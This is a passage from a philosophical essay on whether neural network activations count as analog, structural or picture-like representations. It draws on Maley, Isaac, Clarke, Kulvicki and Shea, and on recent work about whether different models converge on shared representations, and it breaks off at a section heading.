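Engineers commonly run trained language models with weights rounded to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and sometimes to 4 bits. They have also trained ternary networks, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and so carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. These networks are still usable, which suggests that a network doesn't need finely graded weights.

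But activations can be finer than the network's weights. Suppose a unit in a ternary network receives 1,000 inputs, each a whole number from −127 to 127. If none of its weights is zero, its weighted sum can be any whole number from −127,000 to 127,000. Rounding this sum to 8 bits would still leave 256 levels. A readout that combines many units can also be finer than any one of them. For example, the sum of fifty activations, each a whole number from 0 to 15, has 751 possible values.

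Good performance with coarsely rounded activations would not show that the network uses them as labels either. If activations track the size of a quantity, rounding makes them a less precise measure of it, and if each item has a random list of activations, rounding usually leaves the lists distinguishable. Because both kinds of code can work at low precision, good performance there is poor evidence about which kind the network uses.

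One-bit activations are the hardest to count as analog, since an on-off state looks like a label. Nirshberg and Shapiro imagine making a spring scale's steps larger and larger until it jumps only once, at 100 kilograms. Maley agrees that this is still a very coarse analog representation, but he denies that every on-off detector is one. A supermarket conveyor belt, for example, could stop when a carton comes within a certain distance of a sensor or when the carton breaks a beam of light. An engineer could refine the distance sensor to signal ten distances, but couldn't refine the beam sensor in the same way, because a beam is either broken or unbroken.

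When engineers make a one-bit activation by rounding a more precise one, they can apply Maley's test by looking at the original. If the original rose steadily with the temperature, the one-bit version is a crude analog representation of temperature. If the original values didn't follow the order of the temperatures, they weren't analog even before the rounding.

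## What does the isomorphism criterion require?

Rounding an activation gives some different temperatures the same value but doesn't reverse their order. This breaks an isomorphism, which has to be one-to-one, but it need not break a homomorphism, which allows several contents to share a vehicle. Philosophers who use these mathematical terms to define analog representation don't always impose the conditions they intend.

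### Four temperatures and a few heights

A relational structure is a set of things together with one or more relations among them. For example, the temperatures 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C form a relational structure with the relation "lower than". The heights that a thermometer's column can reach form another, with the relation "shorter than".

A map from temperatures to heights gives each temperature exactly one height. A map f is an isomorphism if no two temperatures share a height, every height in the set belongs to some temperature, and for any temperatures a and b,

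a is lower than b if and only if f(a) is shorter than f(b).

A partial isomorphism is an isomorphism between part of one structure and part of another. If a thermometer's tube is too short to show 40 °C, its heights can still match the other three temperatures one to one. A homomorphism preserves relations but may map several temperatures to the same height.

| Map | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |
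|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| Partial isomorphism | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | none |
| Homomorphism | 1 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm |

The homomorphism in the table preserves the relation "no higher than" but not the relation "lower than", because 20 and 30 both map to a height of 2 cm although 20 is lower than 30.

As Isaac (2019) points out in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning until someone says which relations the mapping has to preserve. We can pair the whole numbers one to one with the fractions, so the two sets are isomorphic if only their size matters. But no pairing preserves their order, because there is another fraction between any two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3. Maps of places also differ in which relations they preserve. A topographic map of northern California preserves distances, while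 the map of the London Underground preserves only which stations connect and which line they are on.

The structure can also include operations such as addition. A slide rule, which engineers used before electronic calculators, represents each number by a length proportional to its logarithm. Laying the length for 2 end to end with the length for 3 gives the length for 6, so adding lengths corresponds to multiplying numbers. The lengths also preserve the order of the numbers but not the differences between them, because the marks for 1 and 2 are as far apart as the marks for 2 and 4.

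### Resolution and repeated tokens

*Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* gives two reasons for not requiring an isomorphism. One is resolution, which also ruled out an isomorphism for Maley's thermometer with only 101 heights. On a watch with a ticking second hand, we could map every moment between 14.5 and 15.5 seconds to the 15-second mark, which is many-to-one. Or we could treat those moments as a single content, which makes the mapping one-to-one. Maley thinks different solutions may suit different contexts.

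His other reason comes from a 1971 work on the theory of measurement by Krantz and colleagues. Two slide rules can each have a length that represents five. Under an isomorphism, five can have only one vehicle, so the two lengths would have to be the same length on the same slide rule.

Mallory used to define analog representation by partial isomorphism, but has conceded that homomorphism is better. Mallory's reason is that a system of representation might well have two vehicles for the same content, and requiring a one-to-one match, which Mallory now calls "a very strange condition", would rule out this redundancy for no good reason.

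But resolution and redundancy need maps in opposite directions, because a map can send many things to one but not one thing to many. On the watch, many moments share one position, so the map has to run from contents to vehicles, as Maley's homomorphism does. With the slide rules, two lengths share one content, so the map has to run from vehicles to contents. Maley's homomorphism fails here because it would have to send the number five to two lengths at once. Maley could reply that the vehicle is a type of length, and that both rules have a length of that type. This works for rules of the same size but not for a large rule and a pocket one.

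Neural networks show both resolution and redundancy. The four-bit code described earlier illustrates resolution, because it rounds both 37 and 38 to 39.6 and so represents two contents with the same vehicle. The invented network with a readout for temperature illustrates redundancy, because the vectors (2, 1, 3) and (2, 50, 3) are different vehicles that both give 3.6. Redundancy is common in language models, because the vector for a word changes with the surrounding sentence even when the word describes the same temperature.

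A workable criterion can allow for both by matching groups (equivalence classes) instead of single elements. We first group the contents that the system doesn't distinguish, then group the vehicles that carry the same group of contents. The criterion requires an isomorphism between the groups of vehicles and the groups of contents. One group counts as lower than another if every member of it is lower than every member of the other.

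Suppose a network gives 10 °C a readout of 1.0 in one sentence and 1.1 in another. It gives both 20 °C and 30 °C a readout of 2.0, and it gives 40 °C a readout of 3.0 or 3.2. No one-to-one map between temperatures and readouts fits these numbers. But the groups {10}, {20, 30} and {40} match the groups {1.0, 1.1}, {2.0} and {3.0, 3.2} one to one and in the same order.

We have to settle the groups before checking the order, because otherwise we could remove any mismatch by merging the elements that cause it. With the jumbled thermometer, for example, putting everything into one group would leave nothing out of order. For the same reason, a match across two groups shows much less than a match across fifty.

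### Strict and weak order

Small differences in wording can make a definition of homomorphism much too strong or much too weak. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley requires that if temperature a is lower than temperature b, then the height for a is less than the height for b. Of any two different temperatures, one is lower, so they must have different heights, and the map must be one-to-one. This rules out Maley's own example of a thermometer with 101 heights, the kind of case he wanted homomorphisms to allow.

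Mallory's definition has a similar problem because it requires a relation to hold among the things mapped "if and only if" the matching relation holds among the things they map to. Replacing "lower than" with "no higher than" doesn't help. Suppose 20 °C and 30 °C share a height of 2 cm. Then the height for 30 °C is no greater than the height for 20 °C, so the definition would require 30 °C to be no higher than 20 °C. The definition does allow different elements to map to the same thing if they can tie in the ordering. Activation vectors such as (2, 1, 3) and (2, 50, 3) tie if we order them by their readouts, so Mallory's definition can handle this kind of redundancy.

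The obvious way to weaken Maley's condition is to require only that if temperature a is no higher than temperature b, then the height for a is no greater than the height for b. This lets 20 °C and 30 °C share a height, but it also lets all four temperatures share one, so a broken thermometer stuck at 2 cm would meet the weakened condition. Maley's definition would still exclude this thermometer, because it also requires the height to specify the temperature.

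Maley's resolution, r, solves the problem. For a map m from temperatures to heights, we can require that

- if a ≤ b, then m(a) ≤ m(b), and
- if b is at least r higher than a, then m(a) < m(b).

With r set to 20 °C, the homomorphism in the table passes, because the temperatures that share a height are 10 °C apart. The stuck thermometer fails, because it gives 10 °C and 40 °C the same height. If r were 50 °C, the second condition would never apply to these four temperatures, and the stuck thermometer would pass again. So r has to be smaller than the range of contents.

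### Newman's problem

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell claimed that all we can know about the external world is its structure. Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of things has any given structure. The same objection threatens accounts of representation. If structures match this easily, the claim that a vehicle matches its content is trivial.

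Newman's method works for any pairing. For example, we can pair 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C with heights of 2, 4, 1 and 3 cm, and define a new relation among the heights, "precedes", so that one height precedes another exactly when it is paired with a lower temperature. Then 2 precedes 4, 4 precedes 1, and 1 precedes 3. The pairing is now an isomorphism because we chose the relation to make it one. All 24 ways to pair the four temperatures with the four heights meet the criterion in this way, and so does the random code for the numbers from 0 to 99.

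Maley replies that only the natural order of magnitudes counts, the same requirement that ruled out the jumbled thermometer. Of the 24 pairings, only one preserves that order, and one other exactly reverses it, which Maley also allows.

He concedes that matches of this kind are still common. A statue in his office probably warms and cools with the air, but it doesn't represent the air. He therefore thinks that a homomorphism can only identify candidates, and that we need independent reasons to call something a representation. This matters little when the question is about format. If we already know which height represents which temperature, we can't choose the pairing, and only two of the 24 possible pairings would pass.

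Activation vectors are harder for Maley's reply than heights are, because they have no single natural order. The vector (2, 1, 3) is neither greater nor less than (1, 2, 3). We can order vectors by how far they extend along a direction, but there are infinitely many directions to choose from. If the vectors have at least as many entries as there are vectors, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then some direction w satisfies

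w · v₀ = 0, w · v₁ = 1, w · v₂ = 2, …

where vₙ is the vector for the number n. Random vectors almost always meet the condition about weighted sums. If the engineer who made the random code had drawn lists of 100 numbers instead of 50, there would almost certainly be a direction along which all 100 vectors lay in perfect numerical order. Position along a direction is a perfectly ordinary magnitude, so requiring natural magnitudes is not enough to exclude the random code.

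Testing the direction on new cases does exclude the random code. A researcher could find a direction using the vectors for 50 of the numbers, then check where the other 50 fall along it. In the random code, the new vectors' positions would be unrelated to their numbers. If training had laid the numbers out along a line, most of the new vectors should fall in the right places.

Isaac answers Newman differently. He holds that a claim of isomorphism is about structure specified in advance, and that we should accept the claim only if we have a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. If someone invented a new order for the fractions so that they matched the whole numbers, this wouldn't convince anyone that the two sets have the same order, because the question was about the usual order.

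Isaac's main example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work in the late 1950s, when they recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that nerve fibres carry the pattern of light on the retina to these cells, but not which features of a scene the cells responded to. They tried spots of light and dark without success. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells turned out to respond to edges moving at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't have just defined a feature to fit the cell's activity, because the feature had to affect the cell through the eye and the nerves.

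Isaac makes the same point against Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every physical system runs every program of a simple kind. Putnam divided a system's behaviour into stages and labelled each stage with whatever state the program needed. Isaac objects that Putnam stipulated this structure instead of discovering it.

A neural network easily meets Isaac's condition about a mechanism, since its weights determine which vector each input produces. Specifying the structure in advance is harder. Researchers could choose distance, angle or order along a direction, and these choices can give different results for the same vectors. Isaac accepts that the choice depends on our methods and doesn't think nature determines the right relations. Making the choice before looking at the data prevents Newman's trick but doesn't show that the chosen relation affects what the network does. Many philosophers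 therefore also require that the network's own operations use the relation.

### Measuring an approximate match

Activations are noisy, so a perfect match is unlikely and researchers need to measure how close a match is. Many of their methods rely on the psychologist Roger Shepard's idea of "second-order isomorphism", a match between relations among mental representations and relations among objects. It doesn't require any single representation to resemble its object. In experiments that Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people judged whether two pictures showed the same three-dimensional object from different angles. The time they took increased linearly with the angle between the two views. Isaac notes that Shepard could find evidence for a second-order isomorphism without knowing what mental images are made of.

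Representational similarity analysis applies the same idea to lists of numbers. As Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, researchers take a set of items and calculate how similar each pair is in one space. They do the same in another space, then correlate the two sets of similarities. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions because the method compares only relations within each space. Researchers can also replace one of the spaces with differences in the content itself, such as differences in temperature.

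The table below applies this method to four thermometers, comparing differences in height with differences in temperature. The correlation is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs have the same order by height difference as by temperature difference, and −1 if the order is reversed. The last column gives the distortion, a stricter measure. It is the largest ratio of height difference to temperature difference for any pair, divided by the smallest. A distortion of 1 means that the heights preserve all the differences apart from a change of scale.

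| Heights for 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C | Order | Rank correlation | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 cm | Preserved | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 cm | Reversed | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 cm | Preserved | 0.77 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 cm | Jumbled | −0.9 | 9 |

The third thermometer is analog on Maley's definition because its column is taller at every higher temperature. Its correlation is only 0.77 because the steps between its heights grow. A representation can therefore preserve order and still score low on a measure of distance. It can also score high with some values out of order. With a hundred temperatures, for example, swapping the heights for two neighbouring temperatures would hardly change the correlation.

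Other measures let researchers choose how strict to be. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, look at pairs of items that are close neighbours in both of two spaces. They put the distances in the two spaces on a common scale and give each pair a weight,

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the pair's distances in the two spaces and τ sets the tolerance. The weight is 1 if the distances are equal. If one distance is 10 per cent longer than the other, the weight is about 0.91 when τ is 1 but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

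Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange criteria of this sort by strength. Two spaces that agree on all distances also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on each item's nearest neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, because stretching long distances more than short ones can leave every item with the same neighbours while lowering a score based on the distances themselves. So "nearly isomorphic" can mean different things, depending on whether the measure compares distances, their order or only neighbours.

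### When two models match each other

Many claims of near-isomorphism are about two models rather than a model and the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp review extensive evidence that independently trained networks have similar internal structure. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories in a vision model with ten in a language model, using only the similarities within each model and no examples of correct pairs. They searched all of the about 3.6 million possible pairings for the one that best aligned the similarities, and got up to 100 per cent of the pairs right. This isn't a trivial match of Newman's kind, because they specified the similarities in advance.

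Ramidi and Scharp also review studies in which researchers look for a transformation that lines up one model's vectors with another's. If a rotation lines them up, the two spaces have the same shape, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. A general linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others, so a good fit with one is weaker evidence of a shared shape.

Similarity scores can also be misleadingly high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that longer activation vectors raise some scores even when two models are unrelated. Many researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which tends to give models with more layers higher scores. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images were no longer paired with their own captions,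 recalculated the scores and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled items produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. A common measure based on similarities among all the items had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them.

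You et al. found a similar contrast between neighbours and distances. They also found agreement on a larger scale by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items in each space. Shi et al. dispute part of both results. They calculate that about 88 per cent of the links that the models' trees share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of agreement on a larger scale. They also argue that the fall in the global measure may come from correcting the best score across layers. When they compared fixed layers, scores on the global measure still tended to rise with model size. There is therefore good evidence that models share neighbours, but whether they are converging on the same distances is still open.

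A perfect match between two models does not show that either matches the world. Suppose two thermometers both have heights of 2, 4, 1 and 3 cm at four evenly spaced temperatures, and we compare them by the rank correlation between their pairwise distances. They have a correlation of 1 with each other, but each has a correlation of −0.9 with temperature. The thermometers with heights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 8 cm both preserve the order of temperatures, but their correlation with each other is only 0.77.

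Ramidi and Scharp make a similar distinction. They accept that models share a structure but take no position on whether that structure is accurate, and they reject the further claim that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. In one of their examples, English and Portuguese models both put their word for "dragon" near their words for "serpent" and "monster", and image models do much the same with pictures of dragons. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement can't come from real ones.

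Models might agree for several other reasons. Ramidi and Scharp favor the explanation that models learn from texts and images made by people, which reflect patterns in human experience. People who write about hiking, for example, often mention mountains and trails together because they encounter them together. Some of the shared structure would then come from the world, but only through what people notice and choose to record. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the mathematical methods for producing vectors may impose a common structure on different data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests that hard problems also make the vectors in different models more alike, because each model's attention spreads over many tokens.

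A match between two models also doesn't make one a representation of the other. Oron Shagrir has objected to defining representation by isomorphism because isomorphism is symmetric, while a thermometer represents the temperature but not the other way around. Maley replies that a map has a direction, so a map from temperatures to heights is different from its inverse. This is true, but whenever one structure is isomorphic to another, the second is also isomorphic to the first. Shagrir's objection therefore works against a theory on which isomorphism alone creates representation, but not against Maley, who uses structure only to classify things that are already representations.

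Testing for a match with the world requires a measurement of the world that doesn't come from another model. For cities, researchers could compare the distances between activation vectors with the distances in kilometres between the cities.

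## Must parts of the representation stand for parts of what is represented?

Comparing cities with their activation vectors tests whether relations among many representations match relations among the things they represent. Some philosophers also look for a match within a single representation. According to the parts principle, the parts of a representation stand for parts of what the whole represents.

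Pictures are the standard example of representations whose parts stand for parts of what is represented. Maley points out that if you cut the ears out of a photograph of a cat, you have a photograph of the cat's ears. Similarly, the corner of a map of France that shows Brittany is a map of Brittany. Words don't work this way, since the "w" in "Antwerp" doesn't represent a district of the city. A liquid thermometer doesn't either, although it is analog on Maley's account. When a column 70 millimetres high represents 70 °C, its lowest 10 millimetres don't represent a part of the temperature.

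Some versions of the principle are stricter than others. According to Kulvicki (2014), in *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle*, Elliott Sober wrote in 1976 that "successive snippings never destroy representationality", and Jerry Fodor later claimed that however we cut up a picture of a person, each piece will picture a part of the person. But Kulvicki notes that slicing a layer off the back of a photograph doesn't produce another photograph, so the cut has to go through the features that represent. Clarke (2020), in *Beyond the icon*, counts a representation as iconic, or picture-like, only if relations among its parts also stand for relations among the parts of the thing represented. For example, the eyes are above the nose in both a photograph of a face and the face itself.

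Psychologists have used the principle to explain how much people take in at a glance. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people briefly saw nine letters in three rows and could usually report only three or four. But if a signal just after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could name nearly all the letters in that row, whichever row it was. One explanation is that the visual system briefly stores something like a photograph, which needs no more room for nine letters than for one. Clarke argues that this explanation, which he doesn't commit himself to, works only if parts of the stored image stand for parts of the display.

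### Lines, speeds and coconuts

Infants and many animals can roughly compare the numbers of things in two groups without counting. The psychologist Susan Carey (2004) describes the mental symbols they use as neural magnitudes that grow with the size of the group, and illustrates them with lines of different lengths. She places these symbols in core cognition, her term for a set of innate systems for representing things such as objects, numbers and agents. In a 2009 book, she argued that the symbols are iconic and have parts.

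Clarke explains why lines fit the evidence. How well people tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, so they do as well with 35 and 40 as with 7 and 8, but worse with 40 and 45. Suppose the brain represented numbers with lines, and noise made each unit of line between 2 and 3 cm long. A line for one would be 2 to 3 cm and a line for two would be 4 to 6 cm, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But a line for three would be 6 to 9 cm and a line for four would be 8 to 12 cm, so a line of 8.5 cm could stand for either.

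Carey also claims that a line for three divides into a line for two and a line for one, and that two and one are parts of three. Clarke objects that the evidence supports only the claim that some amount varies with the number, and such an amount need not have parts. A speed of 60 miles an hour could stand for 60 and produce the same pattern of errors, but it isn't obviously made of two speeds of 30. Maley quotes a similar point from Christopher Peacocke, that a neuron's firing rate of fifty times a second doesn't have a rate of seventeen times a second as a part.

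Clarke also imagines someone who counts coconuts by removing a cup of water from a full barrel for each coconut. Noise in the size of the cups would again make large numbers harder to tell apart. But less water stands for more coconuts, so part of the remaining water would stand for a larger number than all of it does.

Carey suggested that larger numbers might make more neurons fire. Some of the active neurons could then stand for a smaller number, as in the run code, where the first ten of the 37 active units are the pattern for 10. But in recordings Clarke cites from the brain area usually associated with this system, each neuron responds most to a particular number. A neuron tuned to five fires most reliably for five objects and occasionally for four or six. This resembles a blurred one-unit code, and the neurons for ten can fire without the neurons for three and seven. The system also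 seems to represent brightness and loudness, which don't have obvious parts. Clarke concludes that these magnitudes are analog but probably not iconic.

Tyler Burge uses "icon" more broadly, for bar graphs, abacuses and colour samples as well as maps and pictures. Maley attributes to him the view that an icon is isomorphic to what it represents. This differs from the parts principle. A set of paint samples could match a range of colours one to one, but half of a sample stands for the same colour as the whole, not for part of that colour.

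### Magnitudes that add up

Maley explains these disagreements by distinguishing extensive from intensive magnitudes. Extensive magnitudes, such as length and mass, have parts and add up when combined. For example, lengths of 33 and 34 millimetres laid end to end make 67 millimetres. Intensive magnitudes, such as temperature and density, don't have parts or add up in this way. The temperature of water at 20 °C isn't made up of 15 °C and 5 °C parts, and mixing water at those two temperatures doesn't produce water at 20 °C.

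| Vehicle | Content | Do parts stand for parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a string (extensive) | Days since a birthday (extensive) | Yes, each inch stands for a day |
| Height of a liquid (extensive) | Temperature (intensive) | No, the content has no parts |
| Firing rate (intensive) | Weight on a muscle (extensive) | No, the vehicle has no parts |
| Colour of a plastic strip (intensive) | Temperature (intensive) | No, neither has parts |

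Maley concludes that the principle applies when both magnitudes are extensive. This is nearly right, but Clarke's barrel is a counterexample, because volumes of water and numbers of coconuts both add up. A slide rule is another, because joining its lengths multiplies the numbers instead of adding them. The principle needs the stronger condition that

m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b)

where m gives the amount of the vehicle for each amount of the content. If the barrel holds 20 cups, then 19 cups of water stand for one coconut and 18 for two, but three coconuts leave 17 cups, not 37. A magnitude that rises with its content meets the condition only if it is proportional to it, so that twice the content always gets twice the vehicle. Maley's definition of analog representation asks for much less, since any steady rise or fall will do.

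He also thinks we lose little when the principle fails. Ten millimetres of liquid is the height the column would have at 10 °C, and the amount it would gain if the temperature rose from 70 °C to 80 °C, even if it does not stand for part of a temperature of 70 °C. Whether a magnitude adds up can also depend on the set-up. Two volts and three volts make five volts in series but not in parallel. Maley thinks the important question is whether we can interpret smaller amounts as if they were parts. This is a good reason not to require every analog representation to satisfy the principle, although the principle still marks a real difference between a photograph and a thermometer.

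### Parts by abstraction

Kulvicki defends the principle by changing what counts as a part. On his version, ignoring some of a representation's features leaves a representation of the same thing in less detail. If you ignore the colours in a photograph and attend only to the pattern of light and dark, you learn about the light and dark in the scene but not about its colours. His post on the blog Aesthetics for Birds (2014) gives further examples. Blurring a photograph removes information about fine detail, while a filter can remove the coarse patterns instead. Cropping is another way to ignore something, in this case everything outside a region.

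A liquid thermometer meets this version. If you can see only that the liquid is between the marks for 73 and 74, you still know that the temperature is between 73 and 74 degrees. The jumbled thermometer fails, because knowing the height roughly would tell you almost nothing about the temperature. The phrase "the freezing point of water" fails too, because it names a temperature colder than 40 degrees but has no feature that stands for "colder than 40 degrees".

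But Kulvicki acknowledges that his revised principle is very close to his condition for being analog. Unlike Clarke's version, it therefore can't separate iconic representations from other analog ones. The principle explains why analog representations are useful to someone who can't see them clearly or doesn't need the detail.

Ball, in *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition*, considers the related idea that properties have logical parts. Being coloured, for example, might be part of being red. This could matter for networks because many of the features they encode are properties, such as whether a noun is plural. Ball also points out that a representation with no smaller parts meets the principle trivially. A single indivisible activation would meet it whatever it represented, so a useful test has to require that the representation has parts.

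### Cutting up an activation vector

The pieces of a photograph are easy to identify, but an activation vector can be divided in several ways. Its most obvious parts are its coordinates, the individual numbers that make it up. Suppose a network represents the fruit in a bowl with two units, one whose activation is the number of apples and another whose activation is the number of pears. The vector (3, 1) then represents three apples and one pear.

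A second network could use the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation turns (x, y) into

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

| Bowl | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 apples and 1 pear | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| 3 apples | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| 1 pear | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

If the parts are coordinates, the first network satisfies the parts principle and the second doesn't. In the first network, setting the second coordinate to zero turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), the vector for the three apples. In the second, the same change turns (1.41, 2.83) into (1.41, 0), which would stand for one apple and minus one pear.

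If the parts are components along feature directions, both networks satisfy the principle. The direction for apples is (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. In the second network, the dot product of the vector (1.41, 2.83) with the apple direction is 3, apart from rounding, so the vector's component in that direction is 3 times (0.71, 0.71), or (2.12, 2.12). This is the vector for three apples, and subtracting it leaves the vector for one pear.

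Directions are usually a better choice of parts than coordinates, because rotating the vectors doesn't change the distances between them, and a layer with suitably rotated weights would compute the same weighted sums. But coordinates matter when a layer applies a function to each unit separately, as many do. A function that replaces negative activations with zero, for example, leaves (0, 1) unchanged but turns (−0.71, 0.71), the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, into (0, 0.71). Coordinates also matter in some image networks, which arrange their units in a grid so that neighbouring units respond to neighbouring patches of the image. A block of coordinates in such a layer stands for part of the image much as a piece of a photograph does.

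A part can also be a vector's component in a subspace that contains many directions, such as a plane. If the fruit network had a third unit for the colour of the bowl, the component in the plane of the apple and pear directions would represent all the fruit and leave out the colour. This also remains true under rotation. But the colour isn't a piece of the bowl, so leaving it out is like ignoring the colours in a photograph. Likewise, the component along a direction that encodes whether a noun is plural is a part in Kulvicki's sense but not in Fodor's.

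Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so components can add up like extensive magnitudes. In the fruit network, adding the vector for one apple to the vector for two gives the vector for three. But this doesn't guarantee that the content has parts. In the earlier invented network, the readout is 3.6 for "warm" and 4.6 for "hot", but the extra 1 doesn't stand for part of a temperature, just as 10 millimetres of liquid in a thermometer doesn't.

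We also can't cut a vector however we like, the way Fodor thought we could cut a picture. The vector (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also the sum of (5, −2) and (−2, 3), and neither vector in the second pair stands for anything in the bowl. In this respect, a vector is more like a sentence. Ball notes that "the dog" is a meaningful part of "the dog is in the park", while "dog is" isn't.

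A whole vector can itself be part of a family of vectors. The 100 vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 could together represent the number sequence, as the dots on a map represent the towns of a region. But then the random code also has parts that stand for parts, because it has one vector for each number. Only Clarke's extra requirement, that relations among the parts stand for relations among the contents, could exclude the random code, and for a family of vectors this requirement is essentially the homomorphism criterion. The family also differs from a map in that the dots are all on the paper at once, while a network may produce the vectors for 37 and 38 in response to different inputs, as a thermometer shows different heights at different times.

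### Within one vector and across many

Matching the parts of a vector to the parts of its content is therefore different from matching the relations among vectors to the relations among their contents. The five codes for the numbers from 0 to 99 show that a code can do one without the other.

| Code | Do parts of one vector stand for parts of its number? | Are vectors further apart when their numbers are? |
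|---|---|---|
| Size | Only if an activation has smaller activations as parts | Yes |
| Run | Yes | Yes |
| One-unit | No | No |
| Decimal | Yes, tens and ones | No |
| Random | No | No |

In the decimal code for 37, (3, 7), the 3 stands for thirty and the 7 for seven. But the vector for 39, (3, 9), is about 9.1 away from the vector for 40, (4, 0), and only 1 away from the vector for 49, (4, 9). A readout with weights of 10 and 1 would still put the numbers in order. If an engineer jumbled the levels, so that an activation of 4 meant the digit 0 and 9 meant the digit 1, no single direction would put the numbers in order, but the two coordinates would still stand for the tens and the ones. So having parts that stand for parts is not enough to make a code analog, and the thermometer shows that it isn't necessary either.

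The two kinds of match also need different experiments. To test for parts, an experimenter could remove the apple component from one vector and check whether the network then behaves as if the bowl contained only a pear. This could work even if the vectors for one, two and three apples were out of order. To test for order, the experimenter would have to compare the vectors for many bowls.

Even in the run code, whether parts of the representation stand for parts of what is represented depends on how the next layer reads the code. The last ten of the 37 active units are never active on their own. If the next layer adds up all the activations, those ten units contribute 10 to the total, just as the first ten do. If it uses only the position of the last active unit, those ten alone would count as 37.

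## Must the network use the structure for it to count?

How the next layer uses a code also matters when we compare relations among vectors with relations among their contents. In the invented network, the vectors for "cool", "warm" and "hot" lie along a direction in order of temperature. If no later layer responded to position along that direction, a researcher could still find the order, but it would not affect what the network does. Many philosophers hold that a structural match makes something a structural representation only if the system exploits the match, meaning that its own operations rely on it.

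Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to explain why a network must use a structure for it to count. In the example, the neurons in a brain differ slightly in colour and can be paired with nearby objects so that redder neurons go with heavier objects. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so this match can't explain any behaviour. Shea's notion of an exploitable isomorphism excludes such matches because it requires relations among representational vehicles to affect later processing or behaviour.

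Williams divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance. A system is causally sensitive to a relation if its processing responds to that relation. The relation's match with the world is relevant to success if the match helps the system do its tasks better. For example, distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances among some asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help it catch flies.

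### Bee dances and place cells

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the more it waggles, the further away the nectar is. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea calls these signals organized, because a single rule maps similar signals to similar contents. He contrasts them with Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. That code is nominal, because two lanterns don't stand for more of anything than one does. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, the code would have been organized.

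Shea defines a structural representation as one in which a relation among vehicles represents a relation among the things they stand for. The bee dance doesn't meet this condition. A four-waggle dance has one more waggle than a three-waggle dance, and this difference matches a difference in distance. But it doesn't represent that difference, because the bees following a dance respond to the number of waggles in it and never compare two dances.

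Shea illustrates structural representation with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. On one hypothesis, a stationary rat plans a route by activating chains of these cells and picking the shortest chain from its starting point to its goal. If so, the activation of one cell by another represents that their two places are close together.

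A circuit that adds falls between these cases. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second for two objects and another fires 30 times a second for three. A third neuron that sums the rates fires 50 times a second, which stands for five on the same scale. Shea denies that this is structural representation, because no relation between the first two neurons represents anything. But the sum is right only because the firing rates are proportional to the numbers. A system can therefore rely on the magnitudes of its vehicles, such as firing rates, without relying on any relation between two of them.

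Shea counts such computations as a neglected advantage of organized families. The familiar advantages are that one mechanism can serve the whole family, small errors in the vehicle cause small errors in the content, and the family extends to new cases automatically. If no bee had ever found nectar 400 metres away, the first to do so would still send the others to roughly the right place.

*Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* questions why we should prefer Shea's definition of structural representation to an older one from C. R. Gallistel. On Gallistel's definition, relations among vehicles must match relations among contents, but the relations among vehicles need not have content themselves. The bee dance might well qualify on this definition, but we would still need some way to distinguish the bees, which respond to one dance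 at a time, from the rat, which compares routes.

### A brain map that may only save wiring

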